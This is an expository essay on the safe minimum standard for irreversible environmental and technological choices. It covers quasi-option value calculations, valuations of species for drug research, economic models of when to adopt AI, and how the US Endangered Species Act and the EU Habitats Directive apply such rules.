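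Minimax regret takes account of that state, but it fails Arrow and Hurwicz's requirement about adding and removing options. Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* points out that this requirement includes Milnor's condition on adding options, which the larger scheme broke. A defender of the standard therefore has to choose between Palmini's argument and Arrow and Hurwicz's. Palmini's seems better, because its weakness appears only when someone adds a particular kind of option, whereas Arrow and Hurwicz's fails in the most realistic of the three games.

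### When experts disagree

Suppose one surveyor tells a homeowner that her roof will last another twenty years, and another tells her that it will collapse this winter. Planning to replace it in ten years as a compromise would match neither surveyor's forecast, and if the second surveyor is right, the roof would collapse before she replaced it.

Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, make a similar point about climate policy. They use Arrow and Hurwicz's result to argue that, when nobody knows the probabilities, a rational choice depends on the ends of the range of expert opinion rather than the middle, which analysts usually use. They apply this to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the costs of global warming, and connect it with the safe minimum standard. They also warn that acting on made-up probabilities may be irrational.

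Their warning about using the middle of the range is convincing. But if the policy depends on the ends of the range, a single expert with extreme views can determine it. Deciding who counts as an expert may then matter more than the rule.

People often have some idea of how likely an event is, but not enough to give it a single probability. Bishop and Scott discuss work by Itzhak Gilboa, David Schmeidler and others on cases where someone would say that the chance of an event is "between 40 and 60 percent". One cautious approach is to judge each option by whichever probability in the range is worst for it.

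In the lottery game, if the chance of finding a cure is between 40% and 60%, the worst case for preserving is 40%. The expected loss is then 10 for the plant plus 60% of 100 for the disease. That total of 70 is less than the certain loss of 100 from developing. If the range were 5% to 60%, the expected loss from preserving would be 105, so developing would be better. This rule is far less extreme than minimax loss, because a remote possibility no longer determines the choice by itself. But it works only if people can estimate the range sensibly.

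Charles Perrings proposed another way to keep remote possibilities from dominating decisions. His "focus loss" is the largest loss that decision-makers find believable, even if they cannot give it a probability. Bishop and Scott illustrate it with a factory that would pollute a river. If officials had a good understanding of the damage to fishing, they would count its expected cost. If the factory would also wipe out a species that might lead to a cancer treatment, and officials found that possibility believable, they would add the treatment's full value. Bishop and Scott like the idea but point out that a possibility that seems absurd today may look obvious in thirty years, when the species is gone.

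All these methods require a list of the possible outcomes and how bad each would be. Bishop had already objected in 1977 that nobody can provide this for endangered species. Under nescience, some of the outcomes are unknown, so the table of losses is incomplete. Bishop and Scott therefore doubt that any of these rules fully applies, and they suggest treating the standard as a rule of thumb. They borrow the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people cannot solve most real problems completely and must work with simplified versions of them. For example, someone who cannot work out the best diet can still sensibly avoid mushrooms she doesn't recognise.

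But a rule of thumb could equally favour development. A government might assume that projects usually bring benefits and stop one only if someone shows a serious danger. So the case for favouring preservation has to come partly from ethics.

### What is fair to ask of the living

Bishop saw the limit on cost as a question of fairness, because the people who develop a species' last habitat get the benefits while later generations are left with the uncertainty.

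This changes the purpose of the intolerable-cost exception. If the standard were only insurance, the exception would apply when the protection wasn't worth what people gave up for it. As a matter of fairness, the exception applies when preservation would require one group of people to give up more than another can reasonably expect of them.

Randall (1994), in *Making Sense of Sustainability*, bases that limit on what the living need. He writes that many ethical systems would require an individual to make a sacrifice for others, but that there is little basis for requiring a whole society to sacrifice itself for later ones. If a generation inherits so little that it must either use up a resource or suffer extreme deprivation, he expects it to use the resource and does not really blame it.

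He concludes that the standard should be high enough to keep any generation from facing that choice. Suppose a village lives on fish from a lake. In an ordinary year, the fish replace their numbers as long as the villagers leave 100 tonnes in the water. In a bad year, they need to leave 150 tonnes. A standard of 150 tonnes would keep the fish from dying out, but the villagers could catch nothing in a bad year, and they need 30 tonnes a year to avoid hunger. They should leave more, perhaps 200 tonnes, if that many fish would grow to 230 even in a bad year. Every generation could then catch the 30 tonnes it needs each year and still leave 200 in the lake.

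Randall's version requires more than preventing extinction, but it requires less of people in a crisis because it is meant to prevent one. He also has a political reason for keeping sacrifices small. No contract can bind a society to protect people centuries later. Any generation can abandon the policy, so it will last only if each generation finds it bearable.

Randall and Michael Farmer argued in 1995 that people with very different moral views could accept such a rule. According to Bishop and Scott, they examined three major schools of ethics and found that all three supported considering a safe minimum standard to protect later generations. Each school could have its own reason. People who judge actions by their results may worry about disaster. Those who think mainly about duties may say that nobody has the right to gamble with what other people need. Those who ask which rules everyone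 would agree to may doubt that people would let the earliest generations take everything if they did not know which generation they would be born into. Toman, in *Economics and "Sustainability"*, likewise suggests that the standard could be a start toward common ground between economists, ecologists and ethicists.

This agreement helps governments, which have to act without first settling moral philosophy. But people who agree that a rule deserves consideration may still disagree about when to abandon it, and in practice that is usually what they argue about. Someone who cares only about results might let the condor go extinct if saving it cost $50 million a year, while someone who believes in a duty to preserve it might accept a much higher cost.

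### The trustee's duty of care

Many people say that each generation holds the earth in trust for the next. Bishop and Scott take the comparison literally and ask what the law expects of a trustee, someone who manages property on another person's behalf. American courts expect more caution from trustees than from people in business who risk their own money. In 1950, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a trustee's primary duty as preserving the trust's assets, with making them grow second.

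Later generations bear the losses from today's decisions but have no say in them. They are like a boy whose aunt manages his inheritance until he turns eighteen. She might invest her own savings in a friend's restaurant, but if she invested his money there and the restaurant failed, she could not excuse herself by saying that the odds had looked good. Poor people alive today, by contrast, can at least say what they want.

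The comparison gives a reason for leaning towards preservation that does not depend on minimax loss or on any particular view of probability. It is less clear what the trustee has to preserve. The aunt may normally sell her nephew's shares and buy government bonds, because her duty is to protect the value of the inheritance, not each item in it. By the same reasoning, a generation could cut down a forest if it left behind schools and hospitals worth at least as much. To get from trusteeship to the safe minimum standard, one has to show that some things in the trust are like a family portrait, which other assets of equal value cannot replace.

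### Richer descendants

Economists answer the ethical argument by pointing out that incomes have risen enormously over the last two hundred years. If incomes keep rising, people in 2200 will be much richer than people are now and better able to deal with their own problems, so it makes little sense for people today to make sacrifices for them.

Bishop and Scott give two reasons for preserving first. First, the usual growth figures overstate how much better off people have become, because they leave out environmental damage and count spending on things like prisons and cleaning up pollution as gains. Second, nobody knows how long growth will continue. The second reason is stronger, because life in rich countries has almost certainly improved a great deal since 1800, even after generous corrections to the figures.

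Randall is more optimistic about markets than many defenders of the standard. He describes a model by Farmer in which young, middle-aged and retired people trade. They are all selfish, but as a natural resource becomes scarce its price rises, which gives its owners a reason to conserve it. Later generations often do well, but they may do badly if the resource was scarce to begin with, recovers slowly and has few substitutes, or if the economy has a run of bad luck. Randall wants the standard as protection against those cases.

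Even a rich society may be unable to replace what it has lost. The economist Robert Solow thought this mattered less than people suppose. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, quotes his view that "we do not owe the future any particular thing". On this view, resources can replace one another, and each generation should leave enough wealth overall.

DesRoches discusses a reply from ecological economists, who point to "critical natural capital", the parts of the environment that people need to survive. In his account, people need all of these at once, so having more of one does not make up for the lack of another. Someone with plenty of drinking water still dies without oxygen. This is a good answer to Solow where it applies, but very few parts of the environment are critical in this sense. People survived the loss of the passenger pigeon and would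 survive the loss of the condor.

A more useful argument for a species like the condor comes from Krutilla and Fisher's work on natural environments, which Bishop summarised in 1977. New technology can often replace the minerals and fuels that development produces without people noticing, as when solar power replaces coal, but people would notice if another bird replaced the condor. As people become richer, ordinary goods become easier to produce while wild places and animals do not, so the relative value of the remaining nature should rise. Randall agrees that richer societies demand more preservation. If so, the wealth of later generations is a reason to expect that they would have paid well to keep the condor.

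This suggests that compensating later generations for a lost species may take much more money than today's prices imply. It does not show that they would prefer every species to the money the living could leave them instead.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics also say that the standard is inconsistent, because its defenders accept ordinary benefit-cost analysis for most decisions and then abandon it when a species comes close to extinction. Randall and Farmer wanted to stop people treating a dollar's worth of ground beef as a fair exchange for 90 cents' worth of biodiversity, but defenders of the standard accept that kind of exchange for almost everything else. The critics argue that if the method is sound, it should already have counted the danger to the species, and if it is unsound, there is no reason to use it for other decisions, such as where to build a road.

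Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, say that the standard is usually presented as only a change of procedure, in which analysts keep the ordinary method but pay special attention to uncertainty near the danger point. They defend a more fundamental change. Economists judge policies by a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how well off people are. Farmer and Randall argue that this formula may be incomplete, and that many moral positions support switching to a different rule where the formula leaves out something important.

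A parent choosing a summer camp does much the same. She trades off price, food and travel time, but she won't consider a camp with a lake and no lifeguard, however cheap it is. This is consistent because both the trade-offs and the minimum come from her concern for the child.

The reply works if the rule changes at a point where something else really changes too. Extinction is such a point, because afterwards people can no longer learn from the mistake and correct it. The reply is less convincing if the standard is set well above any real danger, or if nobody can say roughly where the danger begins. A critic could then fairly ask why a species with 5,000 members should have a price while one with 4,900 should not.

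Farmer and Randall also use the intolerable-cost exception to decide when the switch should happen. Suppose that protecting a species costs $1 million a year while it is common, $5 million once it is scarce and $20 million when only a few dozen are left. A society willing to pay $20 million a year can wait until then, but one that would pay no more than $5 million has to start earlier, before the cost exceeds its limit. They conclude that a society willing to sacrifice less must apply the standard sooner.

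## How is an irreversibility premium computed, and how much does it depend on its inputs?

The irreversibility premium is usually based on quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher (1974) derived in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They compared a government that expects to learn more about the value of a piece of land with one that ignores this possibility. The first government should be more reluctant to develop the land now, and quasi-option value is the extra value it puts on waiting.

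Anyone who accepts benefit-cost analysis, and agrees that the choice is irreversible and that useful information is coming, must also accept the premium. The argument doesn't require a pessimistic rule such as minimax loss or a special duty to later generations. Even so, analysts have often left the premium out. Fisher admits that generations of them, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their average.

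### A two-period example

Suppose the grid operator can close its control room this year or next year. The figures below are undiscounted and can be in any unit of money.

Closing the room now saves 10 in wages this year. From next year, the operator gains 100 if the AI system has no serious flaw. If it has one, the operator loses 150 because it can't rehire the engineers in time. The managers put the chance of a flaw at 0.3.

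Closing now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 35. An analyst who compared this only with never closing the room would recommend closing it now.

But the operator could also keep the engineers for another year while the AI system runs the grid. Suppose the operator will know by then whether the system is flawed. It then closes the room only if the system is sound, so it has a 0.7 chance of gaining 100 and otherwise neither gains nor loses anything. Waiting is therefore worth 70, twice as much as closing now.

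Only part of that 70 comes from learning. An operator that waited and learned nothing would still close the room next year, with an average result of 70 − 45 = 25. Learning therefore adds 70 − 25 = 45, which is the premium. Closing the room now brings in an extra 10, but the immediate gain would have to be at least 45 to justify closing it.

Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, found that they measure slightly different things. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who waits, which is 45 here. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, or 70 − 35 = 35. The difference is the 10 in wages that the operator gives up by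 waiting. Both measures favour waiting, but the 35 already excludes those wages, so comparing it with the immediate gain of 10 would count them twice.

### The general formula

Let p be the chance that the system is flawed, L the loss if it is, and G the gain if it is sound. Let q be the chance that the operator finds out in time.

If the operator finds out, it closes the room only when the system is sound, so waiting is worth (1 − p)G. If it doesn't find out, it has to go by the average, (1 − p)G − pL. It closes the room if that is positive and keeps it otherwise. When the average is positive, learning adds pL, the expected loss that the operator avoids. When the average is negative, learning adds (1 − p)G, because the operator would otherwise have kept the room and missed the gain. In both cases learning adds the smaller of the two amounts, and it happens with probability q:

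premium = q × min(pL, (1 − p)G)

With the original figures and q = 1, this is the smaller of 45 and 70. In the next table, the chance of a flaw and the size of the loss vary, while G stays at 100 and the immediate gain stays at 10.

| Chance of a flaw (p) | Loss (L) | Value of closing now | Value of waiting and learning | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.003 | 150 | 109.25 | 99.7 | 0.45 |
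| 0.03 | 15,000 | −343 | 97 | 97 |

If the chance of a flaw is 0.003 rather than 0.3, the premium falls from 45 to 0.45, and the operator should close the room at once. If the chance is 0.03 but a failure would cost 15,000, perhaps because a long blackout would shut down hospitals and water pumps, the premium is 97. With no record of such failures, the managers may be unable to tell which row describes their system.

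The premium stays at 97 however large the loss becomes, because an operator that learns nothing would keep the room anyway. Learning can then add at most the benefits of a safe closure. The possible disaster instead lowers the value of closing now, giving an expected net loss of 353. To justify closing the room immediately, the managers would need an extra gain of 450 to cover both that loss and the premium. So the premium can't be used alone when the irreversible choice already has an expected loss.

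A lower chance of learning also reduces the premium. In the original example, the premium is 22.5 if the operator has an even chance of finding the flaw in time, and 9 if the chance is one in five. Since 9 is less than the immediate gain of 10, the operator should close the room at once in the second case. This is reasonable up to a point, because waiting for information that won't arrive wastes money. But it also means that an operator has less reason to wait when no test is likely to find the flaw than when it understands the flaw.

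The formula also assumes the operator must close the whole control room or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results for all-or-nothing choices need modification when development can be partial. A real operator could close one regional control room and keep the others, which would require a more complicated calculation.

### The same dam with two premiums

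An analyst with no evidence about p might treat all outcomes as equally likely. In Bishop and Scott's dam example, the chance of extinction is then 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether the analyst lists two outcomes or three.

Suppose the dam will bring a gain of 100 if the fish survives and a loss of 60 if it dies out. Starting work now rather than next year brings an extra 25, and a year's research would settle what will happen to the fish. With two outcomes on the list, the premium is 60 × 1/2 = 30, which is more than 25, so the government should wait. With three outcomes on the list and the same river, fish and dam, the premium is 60 × 1/3 = 20, so the government should build.

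An analyst can avoid this problem by not assuming equal odds, but then needs another source for the probability. The analyst also needs an estimate of the loss. For a species that might yield a cancer drug, Bishop and Scott say an analyst would have to know when somebody would develop the drug, how common the cancer would be by then, what other treatments would exist and how rich the patients would be. For losses far in the future, the discount rate may matter more than any of these. At 3% a year, a dollar lost a century from now counts as about 5 cents today. At 1% it counts as 37 cents, and at 10% as less than a hundredth of a cent.

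### What a species is worth to medicine

Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, tried to estimate the value of the future medicines society loses when a species dies out. Some earlier researchers had multiplied the chance that a species yields a drug by the average value of a drug. Simpson and Craft objected that this ignores competition between drugs. A second good headache pill is worth much less than the first, because most people with headaches already have something to take.

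Their model spreads patients evenly around a circle and places each drug at a random point on it. Patients benefit most from drugs close to them. A new drug therefore helps mainly patients far from existing drugs, and the more drugs there are, the less the next one adds.

They then estimated world drug sales at $300 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, all future sales have a present value of about $10 trillion. They counted about 40% of that, or $4 trillion, as profit before research costs. With 10 million species to search, the model gives one additional species a value of at most $170,000. Subtracting research costs leaves about $33,000.

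The result is sensitive to that subtraction. Simpson and Craft estimated the cost of all future research at about $1.5 trillion, or 37.5% of profits, and rounded this to a third. Without the rounding, their formula gives about $17,000 instead of $33,000. If research took more than about 42% of profits, the value of an additional species would be negative, because searching it would cost more than society gained. They acknowledged this and called the whole exercise "highly speculative".

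Simpson and Craft also estimated the cost of losing a quarter of all species at $111 billion. This is more than $33,000 for each of the 2.5 million species lost, because each remaining species becomes more valuable as the others disappear. The total was only 0.4% of one year's world output, or about 0.01% a year if spread over all future years. Stabilising greenhouse gas emissions would have cost roughly a hundred times as much, so they concluded that the search for new drugs could not justify it. They stressed that they had left out every other reason for protecting species.

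Bishop and Scott doubted that drugs replace one another so easily. Simpson and Craft had remarked that aspirin does not cure AIDS but helps with some of the symptoms. Bishop and Scott replied that this would be little comfort to AIDS patients. In 1999 Craft and Simpson tried a second model that did not assume such close substitutes. They concluded that the value of a species "remains both model-dependent and parameter specific".

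Other economists had estimated what drug companies would pay to protect forest, a narrower measure because it excludes the benefit to patients. Simpson and two other colleagues put the figure at no more than $21 a hectare, even in western Ecuador, one of the places richest in unique plants. In *Valuing Research Leads*, Rausser and Small (2000) estimated $9,177 a hectare for the same forest. They attributed the difference to scientific knowledge, which lets companies search the most promising places first.

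Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested this explanation by running Rausser and Small's model again, searching the places in random order. The value for western Ecuador fell only to $8,836, and even searching the least promising places first lowered it only to $8,455.

Nearly all of the gap came from other inputs. Rausser and Small counted about 40,000 plant species instead of 250,000, which made each one scarcer and raised the value of a hectare by a factor of 12.5. They also assumed that the number of species rises in proportion to the area of forest, while the earlier paper used the standard curve, on which each extra hectare adds fewer new species. This difference raised the value by a factor of four. Different assumptions about the number of searches a year raised it by a factor of 2.5, as did different assumptions about the cost of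 each search, and a small coding error added 10%. Together these changes raised the estimate more than 300-fold. Neither paper included a rigorous defense of its choices, since both were written mainly to make a theoretical point.

Costello and Ward then looked for evidence on each input, using figures on drug approvals, sales and clinical trials, and asking laboratories what they charged to test plant samples. Their average for the most valuable region was $1.23 a hectare. The most favourable combination of inputs gave $300, and allowing companies to search the best species first raised the average to $14. The lower of the two original estimates was therefore much more accurate, though the range was still wide.

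They also calculated that if a mass extinction wiped out three quarters of known plant species and all the undiscovered ones, the average value of the richest land would rise to about $700 a hectare. A hectare is worth little today partly because so much other forest is still standing. An analyst who valued one hectare at a time could therefore approve a long series of clearances, each for a good reason, and find that the forest had become valuable only when little of it was left.

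### Models of AI adoption

Economists have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back.

A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is the chance that a disaster arrives soon, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times what it would then lose. As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more sectors switch, starting with the safest.

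To get a timetable out of the model, Acemoglu and Lensman had to choose a value for every input.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology leads to disaster | 20% | Twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts |
| Average wait for the disaster, if one is coming | 20 years | Their own choice |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% | Their own choice |
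| Damage in an affected sector | 1 to 5 times its output | Their own choice |
| Extra growth from the new technology | 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year | A published forecast for AI and automation |

The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully under the lower growth figure, and almost 60 under the higher one.

A better technology spreads more slowly in the model for two reasons. The model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only when the damage in a sector is greater than what the technology produces there, and where the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

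The timetable depends heavily on the chance of disaster, the first row of the table. At 20%, no sector in the slower-growth case should switch for about 18 years. At 2%, with the other inputs unchanged, the same equation gives full adoption in that case after about 14 years. The delay also comes partly from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that switching gains nothing at first. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values.

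Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning. It works for a drug that researchers can test before sale, but he thinks it works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a laboratory study may not show what a new social media algorithm does to a country's politics.

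Gans therefore considers the case in which people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 a year. Using it everywhere in the first year has an expected net benefit of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. That use reveals whether the damage is real. If it is, people stop using AI, and if not, they gain 1 in the second year. The 60% chance of that gain adds 0.6, which brings the expected total to 0.4, so immediate adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first year.

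This depends on being able to stop. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, learning through use makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. With the benefit still at 1 and the damage at 3, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere at once if the chance of damage were 30%, and not at all if it were 35%. By his equations, a government that can learn from use should start with similar shares of the economy in the two cases, about 58% and 46%.

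If the grid operator lets the AI system run the grid while engineers stay on shift, it gets most of the information that Gans wants from early adoption without the loss that Acemoglu and Lensman want to avoid by waiting. Some harms would still go unnoticed, because the system may behave differently, or people may rely on it differently, once the engineers are no longer on shift.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this kind of middle course for a single firm. The firm can pay the full cost of deploying AI now, wait, or pay a smaller sum for a pilot. With a pilot, the firm learns how AI works in its own organisation, which it would not learn by waiting, and it can still abandon the project. Deployment is irreversible in this model because of the money already spent on it. A model of the control room would also have to include the value of the engineers' lost skills, which is much harder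 to look up.

Delay can also fail to produce useful knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development for safety research now with taking the same pause later. Earlier research protects more of the development that follows, but some of it may no longer apply to more capable models. The paper assumes that a fraction e^(−dΔF) of the knowledge survives, where ΔF is the gain in capability and d is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. If d is 0.7 and capability rises by one unit, about half survives. Pausing now is best if no knowledge is lost and research is equally productive at any time, but pausing later may be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems that anyone can download, also needs a figure for the yearly loss from delay and an assumed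 schedule of exposure to the worst harms.

Losses from delay can reverse the recommendation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive now will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly, even at a high risk of catastrophe. In the grid example, this is like raising the immediate gain from 10 to more than 45. In his introduction, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that he has left out other important factors, including the view that gives priority to reducing existential risk. Adding the interests of people not yet born would greatly increase the loss from a catastrophe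 and could change the recommendation again.

### Assumptions that others can check

Defenders of the premium can reply that disagreements like these are a reason to write the numbers down. Costello and Ward could explain why two estimates differed by a factor of more than 400 only because both sets of economists had published their inputs. Gans could likewise identify the assumption about learning that produced Acemoglu and Lensman's delay. Someone who says only that the risk is too great, or that the cost is tolerable, also makes assumptions about probabilities and losses, but nobody else can see them.

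An analyst can also work backwards to find how likely a flaw would have to be to change the decision. In the original grid example, an operator that is sure to learn in time should close the room now only if the expected loss from a flaw is no more than the immediate gain of 10. That means the chance of a flaw must be at most one in 15 if the loss is 150, or one in 1,500 if the loss is 15,000. The managers can use these thresholds without knowing the exact probability. If every engineer thinks the chance of a flaw is well above one in 15, the managers can keep the room open without settling whether it is 20% or 40%.

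This is the best reply available, and it is probably enough for many decisions. It helps less when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Engineers who have worked with a reliable system for years might agree that the chance of a serious flaw is below one in 15 and still have no idea whether it is below one in 1,500.

Costello and Ward could narrow their range because laboratories publish or quote their prices and regulators keep lists of approved drugs. The operator has records of wages, repairs and every time an engineer had to step in, which would help it estimate how often the system makes mistakes that people can catch. They are much less useful for estimating what would happen after the people had gone, and the operator can't collect evidence about that without closing the room.

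The timing of the correction also matters. Costello and Ward published theirs seven years after Rausser and Small's paper. A government that had used the wrong figure in the meantime could still change its policy for the remaining forest. The operator has only one control room, and if they had already given it up, a correction would come too late.

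## How does endangered-species law apply the rule?

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is one of the closest things to a safe minimum standard that any country has tried. The government protects a species without first estimating what it is worth, and since 1978 it has been able to make exceptions when protection costs too much. Congress passed the original Act five years before Bishop's 1978 article and added the exceptions because of a dispute over a dam, so it was not carrying out the economists' proposal. Still, officials have applied something like the rule to real projects for half a century, under threat of lawsuits from companies and conservation groups.

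### From an absolute duty to a conditional one

The Act protects a species once the government lists it as endangered, meaning in danger of extinction, or threatened, meaning likely to become endangered. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which includes killing, trapping or harming it. Section 7 applies to federal agencies. They must make sure that the projects they carry out, pay for or license do not jeopardise a listed species or ruin its critical habitat, the areas that the government has designated as essential to it. (Critical habitat is a place on a map and has nothing to do with Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone.)

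Sinden (2004), a legal scholar, describes the original Act as the standard example of an "absolutist" environmental law. With a few minor exceptions, its prohibitions depended on biology alone.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, from completing the nearly finished $100 million Tellico Dam. Opponents had sued to protect the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that biologists then knew of only in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The Court held that Congress had meant the Endangered Species Act "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost", and that judges had no power to weigh the fish against the money.

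That is very close to Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1952 wording, that society should meet the standard "under all conditions". But within months Congress amended the Act to create the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from section 7. Groups who say the committee can decide a species' fate nicknamed it the "God Squad" (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). Congress also told the government to consider economic costs when it designates critical habitat. In 1979 it softened the basic duty, so that agencies now have to ensure only that a project is "not likely" to jeopardise a species.

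Bishop published his intolerable-cost exception in the same year that Congress gave the law its own exception by creating the committee. The two exceptions apparently arose for unrelated reasons.

### The tests for an exemption

Few projects reach the committee, because most conflicts end during consultation, with changes to the project. An agency whose project might affect a listed species first consults government biologists. They work for the Fish and Wildlife Service if the species lives on land or in fresh water, and usually for the National Marine Fisheries Service if it lives in the sea. The biologists write an opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species. If it would, they look for "reasonable and prudent alternatives", such as releasing more water from a dam in the spawning season. Under the regulations, these alternatives must be economically and technologically feasible,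 so cost already matters at this stage.

If the biologists can find no workable alternative, the agency can apply for an exemption. So can the governor of the state, or a company that needs a federal permit. The committee consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state, and the state representatives share one vote. At least five of the seven votes must favour the exemption, and the committee has to find that:

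- there is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project;
- the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any other course that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest;
- the project matters to a whole region or to the nation;
- neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act forbids during consultation.

The committee must also order reasonable measures to limit the damage, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat elsewhere, and the applicant has to pay for them.

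The test of benefits resembles an ordinary benefit-cost analysis with a bias towards preservation, because a project's benefits must "clearly" outweigh those of its alternatives. A dam worth $105 million would probably fail the test if a scheme safer for the species offered $100 million. The test compares a project with its alternatives, as Bishop did in measuring the cost of saving the condor.

But Bishop asked whether preservation costs more than the present generation can reasonably bear, while the committee asks whether the project is worth clearly more than the alternative. Somebody therefore has to judge how much conserving the species is worth. If the committee's members valued a species very little, they could allow its extinction to avoid a modest cost, whereas Bishop's rule would require them to preserve it.

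The ban on irreversible commitments addresses a problem that the economists' rule leaves open. Without it, an agency could pour most of the concrete during the consultation and then point out how expensive stopping would be. The grid operator's managers would be doing the same if they dismissed the engineers while the closure of the control room was still under review.

Congress also provided that the committee must grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national security requires one. Nobody used this power until 2026.

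### Leaving land out of critical habitat

The Fish and Wildlife Service may not consider cost when it decides whether to list a species, but it must consider cost when it designates critical habitat. Section 4(b)(2) of the Act, which Earthjustice's *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes, lets the Service leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless leaving it out would cause the species' extinction.

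This part of the Act combines ordinary economics with a floor that has no exception for cost, so its structure is closer to Ciriacy-Wantrup's version of the rule than to Bishop's. The floor is much lower than his, though, because it is set at extinction, with no safety margin. Officials also apply it to one area at a time. A species might survive the loss of any one of ten valleys but not all ten, and ten separate decisions could each pass the test.

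For about two decades the clause made little difference. Sinden explains that the Service avoided designating critical habitat, and that when it did designate some, it almost never found a significant cost. It counted only the costs that designation added to those of listing the species. Bishop used the same reasoning when he warned against counting rules that also protect water supplies as a cost of saving the condor. But the Service also believed that designation added almost nothing to the protection that listing already gave, so the cost came out near zero every time. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected the method in a case brought by New Mexico cattle ranchers.

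The Service then began to produce longer analyses with more numbers, which Sinden thinks was a mistake. She objects that the benefits of saving a species are too uncertain for the analyses to give a definite result, that technical calculations shut the public out, and that the work takes money away from saving species. She prefers what she calls short-cut standards, which American environmental laws of the 1970s often used. For example, a law might require factories to cut pollution as far as they can afford. Officials then have to study only the cost, and they assume that the benefits justify it.

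The safe minimum standard has the same structure, and Sinden gives a practical reason for it that the economists discussed less. A full analysis takes time, and a species may decline past saving before the analysis is done. This argument is weaker if officials can protect the habitat in the meantime, because the delay then costs money but doesn't cause the species to be lost.

The Service used its discretion when it designated habitat for polar bears in 2010. Opponents predicted that the designation would cost oil and gas producers billions of dollars. According to Earthjustice, the Service found these estimates too uncertain to justify excluding the areas, and an appeals court upheld the designation in 2016. An official who wanted to put preservation first could therefore do so by requiring good evidence of the cost before excluding an area.

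### Fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers

Economists have written about the safe minimum standard far more than they have tried to apply it. An exception is *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998), which studies endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin river systems. Both rivers run through the dry south-west of the United States, where farms and cities cannot use water that is left in the river for the fish. The paper concludes that the legal framework of the Endangered Species Act is consistent with the standard, since the government protects the fish first and then considers whether the economic consequences are excessive.

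They looked for excessive consequences with general equilibrium models, which represent an economy as a set of linked markets. If an alfalfa farmer loses some irrigation water, a simple estimate would multiply the lost alfalfa by its price. A general equilibrium model also accounts for the farm worker who finds another job, the dairy that buys feed from further away and the town that pays more for its water. The total can be smaller than the simple estimate because people adjust, or larger because the loss spreads to other businesses. The analyst runs the model with and without the protection for the fish and compares the results.

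The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require putting a price on a fish. It gives officials a measure of what protection costs, and they must decide whether that cost is intolerable. Their decision may depend on which economy they compare it with. A cost of $5 million a year would be 2% of the output of a county that produces $250 million, but only 0.005% of the output of a state that produces $100 billion. Both percentages also leave out how the cost is distributed, including whether a few families lost their farms.

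If the exception concerns fairness, as Bishop thought, who bears the cost should matter as well as how large it is. The government could sometimes correct an unfair burden by compensating the farmers. The cost to society would be about the same, but more people might find it tolerable.

### Overriding public interest in Europe

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 has a different kind of exception. It protects a network of sites called Natura 2000. A national authority may normally approve a project only if it is certain that the project will not damage a site. In 2004, in a case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. The developer's side therefore bears the burden of proof, as under the safe minimum standard, and the standard of proof is high.

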